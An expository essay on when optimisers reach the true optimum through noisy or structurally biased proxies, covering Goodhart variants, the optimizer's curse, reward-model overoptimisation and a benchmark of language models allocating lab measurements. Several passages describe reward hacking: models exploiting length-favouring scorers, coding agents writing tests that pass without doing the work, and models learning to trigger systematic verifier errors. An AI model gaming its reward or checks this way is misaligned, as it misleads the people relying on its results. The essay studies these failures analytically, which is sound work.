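# Structurally biased and merely noisy proxies: when an optimiser finds the true optimum

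## Two ways a proxy can be wrong

Optimisation is the search through a set of options for the one that scores highest on some quantity. That quantity is often slow or expensive to measure, so the search uses a proxy that is easier to measure. Engineers tune a design in simulation before anyone builds it, and AI developers train language models on the verdicts of an automatic checker because no person could read every answer. A proxy always differs in some way from the quantity it stands for. It may be imprecise, like a bathroom scale whose readings wobble, or it may leave out something that helps determine the true value, like a household budget that omits the rent. Repeated measurement reduces imprecision but does not correct an omission, and some omissions lead the search to the same bad option every time. On past data, however, the omission can easily look like the milder fault.

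### A machine with a speed dial

Suppose a machine can run at any speed x from 0 to 10. At speed x it turns out goods worth 10x and suffers wear that costs x², so its true value is

f(x) = 10x − x² = 25 − (x − 5)²

The right-hand form shows that the best speed is 5, that its value is 25, and that missing it by d costs d².

The function f is the true objective, the quantity the owner wants to maximise. The owner cannot observe f directly, so they maximise a visible score g, the proxy, instead. The proxy error, e(x) = g(x) − f(x), may vary from speed to speed. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. An owner who settles on speed 7 gets 21 and has a regret of 4.

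The optimiser is whatever procedure turns scores into a choice, and it need not be intelligent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about language models. A scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness can be exploited whether developers retrain the model, keep the best of several outputs or search for a better prompt. These methods can exploit the defect without any information about it, as long as they can produce long answers and favour them.

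The owner can now choose between two proxies. Proxy A is a gauge that reads f with a new random error at each reading, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Where the figures below depend on the error's distribution, we assume it is normal. Proxy B is a formula with no randomness, g(x) = 10x − x²/2, which includes only half the wear. Its error is therefore x²/2, which is small at low speeds and large at high ones.

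| Speed | True value f | Proxy B | Error of proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the machine has only ever run at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the owner compares both proxies with the true values later recorded in the accounts. Proxy B correlates with the true values at about 0.99. A single reading of proxy A correlates at about 0.87, because the true values at those five speeds have a variance of 74.8, the noise adds 25, and the square root of 74.8/99.8 is 0.87. On that record almost anyone would pick proxy B, and within that range they would be right, because it puts all five speeds in the correct order and proxy A often doesn't. A proxy's selection error is the probability that it ranks the truly worse of two options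 higher. For proxy A, with one reading each of speeds 3 and 4, it is about 34%.

The owner then lets the optimiser choose any speed on the dial. Proxy B keeps rising up to x = 10, so the optimiser picks 10, where the true value is 0, the same as with the machine switched off. The regret is 25, the largest possible for this machine. When comparing speeds 5 and 10, proxy B has a selection error of 100%, while proxy A gets that pair wrong about once in 5,000 comparisons.

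So a good track record is weak evidence about where the maximum lies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not establish that maximising one maximises the other. They also prove that if the proxy's error is at most ε in either direction for every available option, regret is at most 2ε. Write x* for the truly best option and x̂ for the one that maximises the proxy; then f(x*) ≤ g(x*) + ε ≤ g(x̂) + ε ≤ f(x̂) + 2ε. The error bound must cover every available option, not only the tested ones. Proxy B is never off by more than 8 at the tested speeds, but its regret is 25 rather than at most 16, because the optimiser left those speeds and reached one where the error is 50.

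Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a sharper bound, which separates overestimates from underestimates. In the notation used here it reads

regret ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)]

The min term stays small as long as the proxy gives at least one good option a fair score. The max term is the largest overestimate anywhere, and it stays small only if the proxy overrates nothing by much. For proxy B, the min term is 25 − 50 = −25 and the max term is 50, which add up to 25, so the machine meets the bound exactly. A single badly overrated option can therefore ruin the choice, while an underrated one does no harm if some other good option gets a fair score.

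### Fresh, fixed and structural error

Proxy A's error is fresh noise, meaning random error that is drawn anew at each measurement and has the same average at every option. If the gauge read 3 too high on average at speed 9 and was right on average at other speeds, taking more readings would not remove that error, and the gauge would have a second fault in addition to the noise.

Measurement specialists have long made this distinction. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component that on repeated measurement "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide to dietary surveys from the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program at the US National Cancer Institute, states that repeat measures cannot reduce systematic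 error. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, sorts errors more finely by what happens when someone repeats the experiment. The error may stay constant, scatter randomly around zero, scatter randomly around some other value, or change in a non-random way, as when an instrument drifts. Scatter around some other value splits into a constant part and a part that averages to zero. The constant part cannot be detected from the results, however many there are, because it shifts them all equally.

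For an optimiser, fixed random error falls between structural bias and noise. It arises by chance but stays the same however often an option is scored again. Suppose someone reads proxy A once at each of the eleven whole-numbered speeds, writes the readings in a table, and uses only the table from then on. If the reading at speed 7 happened to be 8 too high, the table will always show 29 there. If no other entry beats 29, the optimiser picks speed 7 and loses 4, however many times it consults the table. A reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs, can have the same kind of error, because chance affects which judgements go into its training and the result is fixed once training ends.

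Colclough would still call such an error random. An instrument drawn from a batch has a flaw that stays fixed during the experiment, but the draw was random, and Colclough counts it as part of the experiment. That seems right for stating uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't help an optimiser that has only the one instrument.

Proxy B has structural error, which arises when a proxy lacks or misstates a mechanism that affects the true objective. This error depends on the option in a repeatable way. An optimiser cannot distinguish it from fixed random error using the scores, because both are a function e(x) added to the truth, with the same value at every lookup. They differ when someone builds the proxy again. A new table from eleven new readings would have different errors, and the average of many such tables would come close to f. A second copy of proxy B, written from the same understanding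 of wear, would rank speed 10 best again.

A cleverer optimiser doesn't help either, as a minimal example in *Privacy Aware Learning* (2012) shows. The task is to minimise bθ/2 for θ between −c and c, where b is positive, so the correct answer is −c. The optimiser learns only the slope at each point it queries, and the slope it receives is −b/2 instead of b/2. These are the correct slopes for a different problem whose answer is c, so no procedure can tell the two problems apart. Any procedure that solves the problem it appears to have ends up at c, the worst point available. The same thing happens with the machine above speed 5, where the true value falls while proxy B rises, and no further query to proxy B will show the fall.

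Recent research on language models draws much the same distinction. A common proxy there is the verifier, a program or model that supplies the training reward by marking answers right or wrong. It can make false positives (accepting a wrong answer) and false negatives (rejecting a right one). In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random if, given whether the answer is right, it does not depend on the question or the answer. They call it systematic if it is a function of both, for instance if the verifier passes anything that contains a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers* that this matters in training because the model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but cannot learn to trigger a random one. After surveying 58 studies, they conclude that the structure of the errors matters more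 than the error rate. Taken literally, the definition that Egashira and colleagues use would count fixed random error as systematic, since a fixed mistake about a given answer is a function of that answer. But a model in training may not be able to find and exploit such mistakes, because they are isolated and share no feature, such as a keyword, that it could learn.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

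Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and people began trying to formalise it mathematically only in recent years. Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

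Goodhart's law is too broad as a slogan. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random term, then selecting for a high measure also selects for a high random term, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6′3″. Proxy A fails in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest of the four types to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly. That is fair for well-behaved errors, but *On Goodhart's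 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that results can be much worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare huge errors dominate. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the regressional case is Goodhart's law. It argues that a random seven-footer is still a better bet than a random person of 6′3″, so height, though an imperfect measure, is no worse at the top of its range.

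Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect cannot be avoided. This is true in their notation, where the measure assigns each state of the world a single fixed number, so the noise is fixed too. It need not be true of a gauge that the owner can read again, because each reading can have fresh noise. Their taxonomy gives fresh noise and fixed random error the same label, although the two affect an optimiser very differently.

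Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In one form, called model insufficiency, someone fits a simple model where the terms it neglects are small, and selection then moves to where they are large. Proxy B is a clear example, with half of x² as the neglected term. In the other form, called change in regime, the relationship differs beyond some boundary, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. At speeds 0 to 4, proxy B ranks every option correctly, and the only sign of the problem is an overestimate that grows from 0 to 8.

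Causal Goodhart comes from changing the world instead of only selecting from what is already there. Someone who uses a wind-speed model to site windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind. A machine owner who noticed that the casing is warm on good days and fitted a heater to warm it would be making a cruder version of the same mistake. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) finds it in AI coding agents: among human programmers, unit tests are a symptom of careful work, but an agent told to add tests can write ones that pass without doing that work.

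Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. In a possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Campbell's law, which also falls in this category, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

Regressional Goodhart, then, corresponds to random error, and the other three correspond to missing structure, which may be a term in the formula, the effect of the intervention, or the response of other people. This division is not always clean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind. Its example is a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting on its scores yields longer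 answers that are no better. By the definitions above, that error is structural because it rises with length in a repeatable way, whatever curve it produces in an experiment.

Conversely, Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a cause missing from the model may simply behave like extra noise. Suppose humidity affects the machine's running costs, and proxy B omits it too. If humidity varies from day to day regardless of speed, it raises and lowers the results for all speeds alike, and the error averages out over a season. An omitted mechanism does harm when its effect depends on the option chosen.

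### Two questions to ask of any error

Whether an optimiser can find the true optimum through a faulty proxy depends on whether the error averages out when the optimiser scores the same option repeatedly, and whether any remaining error changes which option ranks first.

A proxy whose error does not average out can still find the true optimum. One that reads exactly f + 100 is wrong by 100 at every speed but still picks speed 5. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule that multiplying the true objective by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves every ranking, so numerical disagreement alone does not establish a defect that matters. Constant offsets matter to metrologists because they need the value itself, but optimisation only requires the proxy to rank the best option first.

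| Proxy for the machine | Does its error average out? | Does the error change which speed ranks first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge (proxy A) | Yes | Often on single readings, hardly ever after enough of them |
| Table of one old reading per speed | No | Depends on the luck of those readings |
| Half-wear formula (proxy B) | No | Yes, from 5 to 10 |
| True value plus 100 | No | No |

Even a proxy that moves the optimum can be worth using if it doesn't move it far. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, work this out for a company that adjusts a product one small step at a time and keeps a change when an experiment shows a statistically significant gain. With an unbiased but noisy metric, the product ends up wandering around the true optimum. With a biased metric, it wanders around a point at distance μ from it. The average long-run loss is

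½ r (μ² + v/γ)

where r is the curvature of the true objective, v is the spread of the wandering under the unbiased metric (its variance), and γ is the factor by which the biased metric improves the ratio of signal to noise. The biased metric wins when μ² < v(1 − 1/γ). A surrogate that is slightly off but much less noisy can therefore beat an honest measurement, and Ting and Hung object to the idea that only unbiased metrics are correct. But better precision shrinks only the v/γ term. The μ² term stays, and it grows with the square of the displacement, whereas the loss from noise grows only in proportion to the noise. For the machine, r is 2 and proxy B has μ = 5, so its bias alone costs 25 at any level of precision.

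## Why fresh noise averages out, and what that costs

Averaging extra readings reduces the error in proxy A but not in proxy B. Suppose the owner takes n independent readings at one speed and averages them. Each reading is f(x) plus an error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The average therefore has variance σ²/n, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is σ/√n. Averaging four readings halves the noise, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

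Choosing between two speeds means comparing two averages, and the standard error of their difference is √2 × σ/√n. Speeds 4 and 5 are worth 24 and 25, and proxy A has σ = 5. The gap of 1 equals two standard errors when 1 = 2 × √2 × 5/√n, which gives n = 200.

| Readings at each speed | Standard error of the difference | Chance of preferring speed 4 to speed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 44% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 16% |
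| 200 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.003% |

In general, this standard requires 8σ²/gap² readings per option, so halving the gap quadruples the number of readings. Separating speed 4.9 from speed 5, a gap of 0.01, would take two million readings at each speed. But an owner who confuses the two loses only 0.01, so the comparisons that need the most readings are also the ones where a mistake matters least.

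### From two options to a whole dial

Suppose the owner considers only the eleven whole-numbered speeds. Speed 5 beats its nearest rivals, 4 and 6, by 1. Once every average is less than 0.5 from its true value, the average at speed 5 is above 24.5 and all the others are below it, so the owner picks correctly. By the law of large numbers, each average converges to its true value, and because there are only eleven, they eventually all stay that close. In *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, Kleywegt and Shapiro prove this for any finite set of options and show that the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with n, provided very large errors are rare enough.

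Averaging out the noise can still take many draws. In an example adapted from theirs, a rare event has a 1 in 1,001 chance of occurring on each draw. A gamble gains 1 on ordinary draws and loses 2,000 on the rare one. An insurance policy costs 2 on ordinary draws and pays 1,000 on the rare one. Doing nothing yields 0 and is the best option, since the other two each lose about 1 per draw on average. But in any sample of 500 or fewer draws, one of the other two looks better than doing nothing. The gamble looks best if the rare event is absent, and the insurance looks best if it occurs.

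All of this holds as long as the errors have the same average at every option, even if that average isn't zero. If the average error b(x) varies with speed, the average reading converges to f(x) + b(x), and the owner ends up choosing the speed that maximises that sum instead of f(x). The spread of the errors can vary with speed. A gauge that shakes more at high speeds needs more readings there, but no correction.

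On a continuous dial there are infinitely many averages, and it is no longer enough for each of them to converge separately. Imagine an averaged curve that matches f except for a spike of height 30 somewhere between speed 0 and speed 1/n. At any fixed speed the spike eventually passes by, so the curve converges to f there. Its maximum nevertheless stays on the spike, near the worst end of the dial. Bates and So (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, give two conditions that together prevent such failures:

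- Uniform convergence: the largest error anywhere on the dial shrinks to zero.
- Separation: options more than any given distance from the optimum fall short of it by some definite margin. Otherwise a tiny error could send the choice to a distant option that is almost as good.

The machine satisfies the second condition, because a speed that differs from the best speed, 5, by d has a regret of d². If the averaged curve is within ε of the true curve everywhere, regret is at most 2ε by the bound from Sienicki and Sienicki, so d is at most √(2ε). For example, if the averaged curve is never off by more than 0.5, the owner's chosen speed is within 1 of the best speed.

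In many problems, a single random draw can score every option at once, even when there are infinitely many. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, use the example of a seller who must choose a stock level before knowing demand. Each simulated season gives a profit for every possible stock level. The true optimum is 2.23 units. The stock level with the highest average simulated profit was 1.46 after 10 seasons, 1.44 after 30, 1.54 after 90 and 2.02 after 270. Convergence need not be steady, and in this run tripling the sample from 10 to 30 seasons brought no improvement.

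The same theory applies to choosing which products a shop should offer. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) points out that with enough simulated draws of customers' preferences, the answer gets as close as desired to the optimum under the model that generated them. This is the shop's true optimum only if the model is right.

### Noisy steps of shrinking size

The owner does not have to measure every speed well. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), the experimenter looks for the level x at which the average response equals a target α, and takes one noisy response y at a time. The rule is

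xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

If the response is below the target, x goes up, and if it is above, x goes down. The step sizes aₙ shrink according to two conditions, in their usual form:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞  and  a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the steps cover any distance from the starting point. The second keeps the total variance from the noise finite. The sequence aₙ = 1/n satisfies both. Robbins and Monro proved that with such steps the expected squared distance from the right level goes to zero, if the responses are bounded and their average rises through the target.

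To find a maximum, the experimenter looks for the point where the slope is zero. The machine's slope at speed x is 10 − 2x. Suppose the owner has a meter that reads this slope with a fresh error εₙ each time, and moves the dial by aₙ times the reading, with aₙ = 1/(2n). Ignoring the ends of the dial, the algebra collapses to

xₙ₊₁ − 5 = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)/(2n)

The distance from the best speed is half the average of all the errors so far. Shrinking the steps therefore also averages the errors, but across the speeds tried along the way instead of across repeated measurements at each speed.

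Both conditions matter. If the owner keeps the step size at 0.1 and the meter's errors have standard deviation 5, the dial keeps wandering around speed 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the step size starts at 0.1 and halves every time, an owner who starts from speed 0 stops at about 1.75 on average, because the steps shrink too quickly to reach 5.

The errors must also have mean zero, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic approximation* specifies. If the slope meter read 2 too high on average, the same rule would converge to speed 6. An owner without a slope meter can estimate the slope from readings at two nearby speeds. Weisstein's *Robbins-Monro Stochastic Approximation* credits this version to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952). This version magnifies the noise, because it divides a noisy difference by a small distance.

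### The optimizer's curse

Even an optimiser that chooses well will usually overestimate the value of what it has chosen. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), and it is the same effect as regressional Goodhart.

The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line. With x* the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest score,

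g(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − f(x*) ≥ g(x*) − f(x*)

The first step holds because x* is at least as good as x̂, and the second because x̂ has the highest score. The right-hand side averages zero when scores are unbiased, so the winner's inflation on the left averages zero or more.

For options of equal true value with independent normal errors, the inflation averages 0.56σ with two options, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. If the owner had ten identical machines and took one proxy A reading of each, the highest reading would be about 7.7 too high on average. The owner would lose nothing by choosing that machine, since all ten are equally good. Inflation is therefore a separate problem from choosing the wrong option, and it can be largest when every option is equally good.

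Smith and Winkler also worked out the case of three options spaced a distance Δ apart. Their published inflation figures were too low, because of an error in a simulation, and their correction of 2007 gives these:

| Spacing Δ, in units of σ | Average inflation, in units of σ | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

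The winning reading is inflated even when the choice is right. When the owner reads speeds 4 and 5 once each and speed 5 correctly wins, its reading is on average 2.5 too high.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again and use only the new readings, whose errors played no part in the selection. Kleywegt and Shapiro recommend this, with a larger sample for the final estimate than for the search. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each score towards a prior estimate, with larger adjustments for noisier scores. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. A hierarchical analysis partly answers this objection by estimating the spread of true values from the scores. A statistician notes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler's paper took this approach, as did one the statistician co-wrote a year later.

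If every option has the same prior and equally noisy scores, this shrinkage lowers the estimates without changing their order. It can change the choice when some scores are less noisy than others. The eleven whole-numbered speeds have true values with mean 15 and variance 78. With those figures as the prior, a single proxy A reading of 30 shrinks to 26.4, while an average of 29 over four readings shrinks only to 28.0, so the option with the average of 29 is chosen.

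### Exploring and confirming on a fixed budget

In the theorems, n can grow without limit, but a laboratory may have money for only 60 measurements. Each repeat then uses a measurement that could have tested a new candidate. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how language models handle this trade-off in Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign in which the experimenters know every true value.

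Each candidate is one of 160,000 four-letter strings, and only the top 7% are viable. Each campaign starts from a middling viable candidate and runs for 15 rounds of four measurements. The simulator rejects orders for non-viable candidates, and about 15% of the remaining orders fail at random. The rest return the true value plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. At the end the model nominates one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value. Karim and Keon used one generated landscape, the grid, and measured data on two real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the proteins' amino-acid letters because, with the real letters, Opus 4.7 named GB1's best measured variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns.

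They divide regret into two parts. Exploration loss is how far the best candidate measured falls short of the best in the landscape. Selection loss is how far the nominee falls short of the best candidate measured. For comparison they wrote simple scripted strategies. One of these, the guessing rule, spends one slot per round on the grid re-testing its current best and the others on untried neighbours of it. The grid results, where the best possible value is 8.76, were as follows:

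| | Share of slots spent on re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss | True value of nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

All five models did worse than the guessing rule. Opus, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. Gemini Pro explored about as widely as the guessing rule, but then often nominated a candidate because of a lucky reading. In 78% of its campaigns, it had measured its nominee only once.

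Noise was only part of the reason for the heavy re-testing. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, the three models still spent about half to nearly all of their slots on repeats. Giving the models either a running summary of the readings or a description of the landscape changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points. Giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates cut it by 18 to 31 points, because the models had few new candidates of their own to propose. On GB1, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek tried on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, and the list raised the true value of their nominees by more than three units.

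Gemini Pro's fault was harder to repair. Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns, using the last round to re-test its top three candidates, and recovered about 23% of the selection loss. Gemini Pro had dozens of candidates with one reading each, and four more readings could check only a few. Shrinking the existing averages gained almost nothing, as expected when most of them rest on a single reading.

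Repetition alone could not have reliably identified the grid's best candidate. The tenth-best candidate is only 0.32 noise standard deviations below the best, so by the two-standard-error rule, telling them apart takes about 78 readings of each, more than the whole budget. On the proteins, the top candidates are much further apart, and the best scripted strategy hardly re-tested. Repeats began to help only when Karim and Keon raised the noise to about four times its realistic level on PhoQ and eight times on GB1.

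The models worked without tools, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and four of the five date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer agents with tools and more reasoning may divide a budget differently. Wellocate also leaves out drift and errors shared by a whole batch of measurements. Repeating measurements in a real laboratory can reveal these too, so some re-testing that looks excessive in the simulation could be worthwhile in practice.

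## Random errors that stay fixed

All the remedies for fresh noise require new readings, which a trained reward model cannot provide because its errors are fixed. Sampling verdicts from a language model judge does add some fresh noise, but averaging them removes only that noise and leaves any errors in the model's average verdict.

### How chance gets into a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. A labeller, human or machine, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the labeller picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

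1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the true values of the answers. If the better answer is worth 0.7 more, the labeller picks it about two times in three. Training then adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded labels as likely as possible. Suppose this pair occurs once in the data and the labeller happened to pick the worse answer. Training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction, and the scores of similar answers move with them. The labeller's slip was random, but the resulting error is now part of the function. More labels before training do reduce this error, because slips on similar answers partly cancel.

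In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) isolated the random error that comes from training seeds rather than labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, identical except for the random seed that sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, changing only the seed. On fresh examples of the kind used in training, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, on a task of summarising Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Because the models differ only in their seeds, these disagreements come from fixed random error. A developer who trains only one model would see no sign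 of this error.

### Choosing the best of K candidates

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-K selection, in which a language model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This favours answers with high true values and answers with large positive errors in their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the second effect.

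Call the errors of the K candidates e₁ to e_K. Assume that each has mean zero and that the average of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Normal errors with variance v satisfy this condition, as do others whose large values are equally rare. The winner's overestimate cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, and for any positive λ

exp(λ · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max e)] ≤ E[exp(λe₁) + … + exp(λe_K)] ≤ K · exp(λ²v/2)

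Here E means the average. The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the sum includes the largest term. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max e] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which yields

E[max e] ≤ √(2v log K)

Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 5, and the reward model adds independent normal errors, also with standard deviation 5, so v = 25. All values in the table are averages, measured from the mean candidate.

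| Candidates K | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate | Bound on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 21.5 |

Half of the winner's score is error at every K, because true values and errors have the same variance. Searching a thousand times as many candidates only doubles the bound. Regret also grows, from about 2.2 to 5.6. Afrin and Shihab's general bound on regret, 2√(2v log K), is very loose. In their simulations of 120 settings, average regret stayed below 12% of it.

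The winner's true value still rises down the table. This kind of error wastes some of the selection but doesn't make further selection harmful. The inflation in the winner's score is another case of the optimizer's curse, but scoring the winner again with the same reward model would not reveal it.

### The overoptimisation experiments

Real reward models can do worse than this, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-K selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

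The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-K selection the gold score, measured as a gain over the starting point, followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-K selection the KL divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 6 at K = 1,000 and 10 at K = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to K = 1,000 and then confirmed it at up to 60,000.

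The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher, so the labels behind this curve contained no noise, although people often cite the curve as an effect of noise. The proxies' errors came from their limited data and size. Going through the same labels four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many labels improved it substantially.

Nor could independent normal errors have produced the fall. With such errors, the average true value at a given score, measured from the mean, is the score multiplied by

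Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e))

and that always increases with the score, as in the table above. Gao and colleagues make this argument themselves. They put the fall down mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the training data. Some of the errors out there would presumably differ in a proxy trained on other labels, and some would recur. The experiments do not separate the two, so the curve does not show how much of the damage was fixed random error.

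Later work extended the result to direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also describes these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the gold score. Overoptimisation therefore persists without an explicit proxy, because the preference data still contain only limited information about the truth.

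The other question was how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. They recommend increasing the budget in step with log M, because a larger budget risks overoptimising. The peak gains in their experiments closely fitted the √log M pattern. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

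Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, drawing each label once from the Bradley–Terry model and keeping it fixed throughout training. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. Peak gains still grew in roughly the same way, though the fit was looser. For the smallest proxy, R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and a curve in log M fitted just as well. They suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. With enough labels, training can therefore still work when a third of them are reversed, as expected when the errors are independent.

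### Errors with heavy tails

The bound √(2v log K) assumes that very large errors are very rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and then selection can go almost entirely to waste. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model optimisation as keeping only the options whose score is at least t, and ask what happens to their average true value as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions exactly:

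- The true value f and the error e are independent, and f has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(f > t) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, when selection is extremely strong, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options, which is the same result as picking at random.

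If the true value f and the error e are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option that scores 10 most likely has about 5 of each, because each extra unit of either reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, an error above 10 is only eight times rarer than one above 5, while a true value above 5 still has a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. Nearly every option that scores above 10 then combines a huge error with an ordinary true value. The true value averages about 0.3 among these options and 0.03 among options that score above 100.

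The opposite result holds for light tails. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows, and f has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound. This holds even if the errors are much larger on average than the true values, although progress is then slow.

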